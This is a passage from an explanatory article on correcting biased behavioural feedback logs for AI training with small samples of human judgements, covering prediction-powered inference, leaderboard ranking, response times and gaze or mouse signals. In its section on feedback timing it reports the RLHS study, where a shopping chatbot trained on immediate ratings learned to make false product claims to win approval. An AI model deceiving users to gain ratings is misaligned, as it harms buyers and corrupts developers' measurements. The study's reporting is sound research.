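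where the gap is signal minus judgement, n is the size of the sample and N the size of the log. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3, then 500 overlapping cases give a variance of 0.3²/500 = 0.00018, compared with 0.0005 from the judgements alone. The 500 judgements do the work of about 1,400, and the 95% margin of error shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.6.

A standard deviation of 0.3 is optimistic. To reach it, a signal that is a plain vote for A or B has to match the judgement about 91% of the time. The mouse and gaze model in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* matched people's choices 64% of the time. At that rate, the gap between signal and judgement has a variance of about 0.36, so the corrected estimate has a variance of 0.00072 and the developer would do better to ignore the log. A log of such votes helps only if they match the judgement more than 75% of the time.

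*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by multiplying the signal by a weight λ, both in the log and in the sample. With a large log, the best λ is the covariance of signal and judgement divided by the variance of the signal, so a signal uncorrelated with the judgements gets a weight of zero. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), this reduces the number of judgements a study needs by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in judgements that the signal explains. A signal that is right 64% of the time has a correlation of 0.28 with the judgement and an R² of 8%, so 500 judgements combined with it give about the same precision as 540 without it.

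Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, note that the gains from this weighting are often small in practice. They suggest one reason is that a signal can be informative about some cases and misleading about others, so that its overall correlation with the judgement is zero. In their example, using the signal only where it rises with the outcome keeps the estimate unbiased and cuts the variance by up to 16%. The same problem could easily occur in chat logs. If people copy factual answers they like, but copy faulty code to complain about it, a developer should count copies of factual answers and ignore copies of code.

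### Ranking models and training them

Most recent uses of the method replace the behavioural log with an AI judge's verdicts, which are also cheap and biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to automatic scores for model outputs, and the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ even when the score is biased. The method could also help rank models. In October 2026, the maths leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had so few votes that the top model's true rank could have been anything from 1 to 29.

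Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, ranked ten models using 10,000 human votes and another 30,000 prompts that only an AI judge had assessed. This reduced the mean squared error of the models' scores by 36% compared with using the votes alone, and raised the chance of getting the whole ranking right from 29% to 36%.

Sites like Arena choose which models to compare partly based on earlier votes, which makes the standard method unreliable. When the simulated site favoured comparisons among the leading models, the usual PPI++ intervals, which should contain the true difference 90% of the time, never contained it for at least one pair of models. Sargent and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that its comparison would be chosen, much as search researchers reweight clicks. Their intervals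 contained the true difference at least 88% of the time for every pair.

However, the votes came from a reward model that always picked the answer it scored higher unless the two scores were nearly equal. Real voters are less predictable, so an AI judge would probably explain less of their behaviour and save fewer votes.

Training raises a harder question, because human labels may be so scarce that correcting the bias adds more error than it removes. Suppose the developer subtracts only a fraction a of the average gap. If the log is large, its bias is b and the full correction has variance v, then

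mean squared error = (1 − a)²b² + a²v, which is lowest at a = b²/(b² + v)

With the running example's 500 judgements, the best a is 0.93, so the result is almost the same as subtracting the whole gap. With 20 judgements, v is 0.09/20 = 0.0045, so the fully corrected estimate has a larger mean squared error than the raw log, at 0.0025. Subtracting 36% of the gap reduces the error to 0.0016, which is lower than both.

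In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to every step of training, combining a few trusted labels with many from an AI model. They prove that the number of trusted labels sets a minimum variance for any unbiased correction, which more AI labels can't reduce unless the two kinds of label give perfectly correlated training signals. Their method accepts some bias and adjusts the fraction during training. It outperformed earlier methods in training reward models and policies when human feedback was scarce.

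But the developer has to estimate the bias from the same few labels. In the example with 20 judgements, the estimate of a 5-point bias would typically be off by 6.7 points. The paper's largest preference experiment also used UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, so it probably provides little evidence about correcting an AI with human judgements.

### Which judgements should correct the log?

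On average, the corrected share equals the share the judges in the small sample would produce if they judged the whole log. If they favour longer answers, the corrected share is biased in the same direction, and its narrow margin of error makes it look trustworthy. In the example with 500 judgements, the correction does more harm than good once the judges' bias exceeds about 4.8 points. Repeating items would expose judges who are guessing, but not a bias they share.

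The sample also has to represent the log. If only the most satisfied users answer a pop-up question, the average gap describes only those users. A developer should choose cases at random and follow up with people who don't reply. Even then, the result covers only users who let the company keep their conversations.

| Source of judgements | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Facts, code, medical advice | They may not know what the user needed |
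| Users, after they have acted on the answer | Advice and recommendations | Many won't reply, and good advice can turn out badly through bad luck |
| Outcomes, such as passed tests or kept code | Work that somebody goes on to use | People keep work they haven't read, and most conversations have no recorded outcome |

Expert judgements are a poor way to correct behavioural logs when the answer depends on the user's taste, because the correction would treat real preferences as errors. Asking users directly suits such cases better, and video platforms have tried it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that learns from clicks, viewing and skips while keeping its rankings in line with a small number of questionnaire answers. It assumes that these answers directly reflect true satisfaction. That could be wrong for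 videos that viewers are embarrassed to like, just as people may not admit to enjoying divisive tweets.

The timing of a request for feedback can matter as much as whether users are asked at all. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot and 200 participants. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product. The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot on a language model's immediate feedback and another on its feedback after a simulated outcome.

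| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings would have ranked the worse chatbot slightly higher. It had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution, and participants could not check them until afterwards.

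On the same task, the gap between early and late ratings was 1.09 points for the deceptive chatbot and almost zero for the honest one. A developer who measured the gap on the honest chatbot and applied that correction to the deceptive one would have corrected almost nothing. Developers therefore need to measure the gap again whenever training changes the model, especially when the model has been trained on the signal being corrected.

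Participants gave the second rating minutes after the first, so the experiment shows the value of learning the outcome rather than of waiting. They were also shopping to meet an assigned requirement, not for themselves. There appears to be no published study that corrects a behavioural log with ratings given days later, or with a record of which code people kept.

### Response time as a measure of strength

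Developers can also learn more from each careful judgement by recording how the annotator made it, such as how long they took. A label shows which answer the annotator chose but not how strongly they preferred it, and psychologists have long observed that people decide faster when the choice is easy.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard account of this, the drift-diffusion model. Evidence for one answer or the other builds up with random jitter until it reaches a threshold, and then the person chooses. If r is the difference in reward between the better answer and the worse one, and the threshold is 1, then

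chance of choosing the better answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

average decision time = tanh(r) / r

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as r grows. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry rule, with the scores on a different scale. When r rises from 2 to 3, the chance of choosing the better answer barely moves, from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the average decision time falls by 31%. Time is therefore most useful for lopsided pairs, where nearly everybody gives the same label.

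In the researchers' experiments, including one on images, reward models that used both response times and choices had lower errors. But the researchers simulated all the response times and choices with the same drift-diffusion model that their method assumes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves under a similar model that labels with response times can adapt a reward model to a new person's tastes, which labels alone can't always do. That result also depends on the model matching how people behave.

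Real response times have worked less well than simulated ones. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to predict bigger reward gaps for the faster ones. Ranking each annotator's comparisons separately removes differences in reading speed between people. With simulated times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a standard reward model to match its performance. With real times from MultiPref, a set of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, it performed poorly. MultiPref's annotators also had to explain their choices and rate each answer's qualities, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision.

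Other measures of preference strength in the same data did better. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. However, this requires four people to label each pair, and a habit they all share, such as choosing the longer answer, would look like a strong preference.

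### Reading traces from annotators

Some work on gaze predicts eye-tracking features instead of recording them from annotators. The reward model in *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) uses features that another model predicts from the text of the prompt and response. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on this approach, using predicted reading times. Such features might help a reward model account for what readers usually look at, but they contain no information about the particular person who gave the label.

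The mouse and gaze study recorded real annotators, and its 64% accuracy is based on 695 comparisons. The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight language models. Response quality improved by an average of 0.35, compared with 0.12 when the predictions came from a model that saw only the text. Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy more than removing the gaze data, which is convenient because any website can record mouse activity. Gaze data helped mainly with short responses.

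The 64% is probably too high because the researchers chose the model's 50 best features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested it on. Features that matched the choices in those comparisons by luck would have survived the selection.

The mouse signal may also bring back a bias toward long responses, because people have to move the mouse into a long response to scroll through it. A policy trained to maximise the signal could then learn to write longer responses. A developer could test for this by giving some annotators a window tall enough to show every response in full and checking whether mouse movement still predicts their choices.
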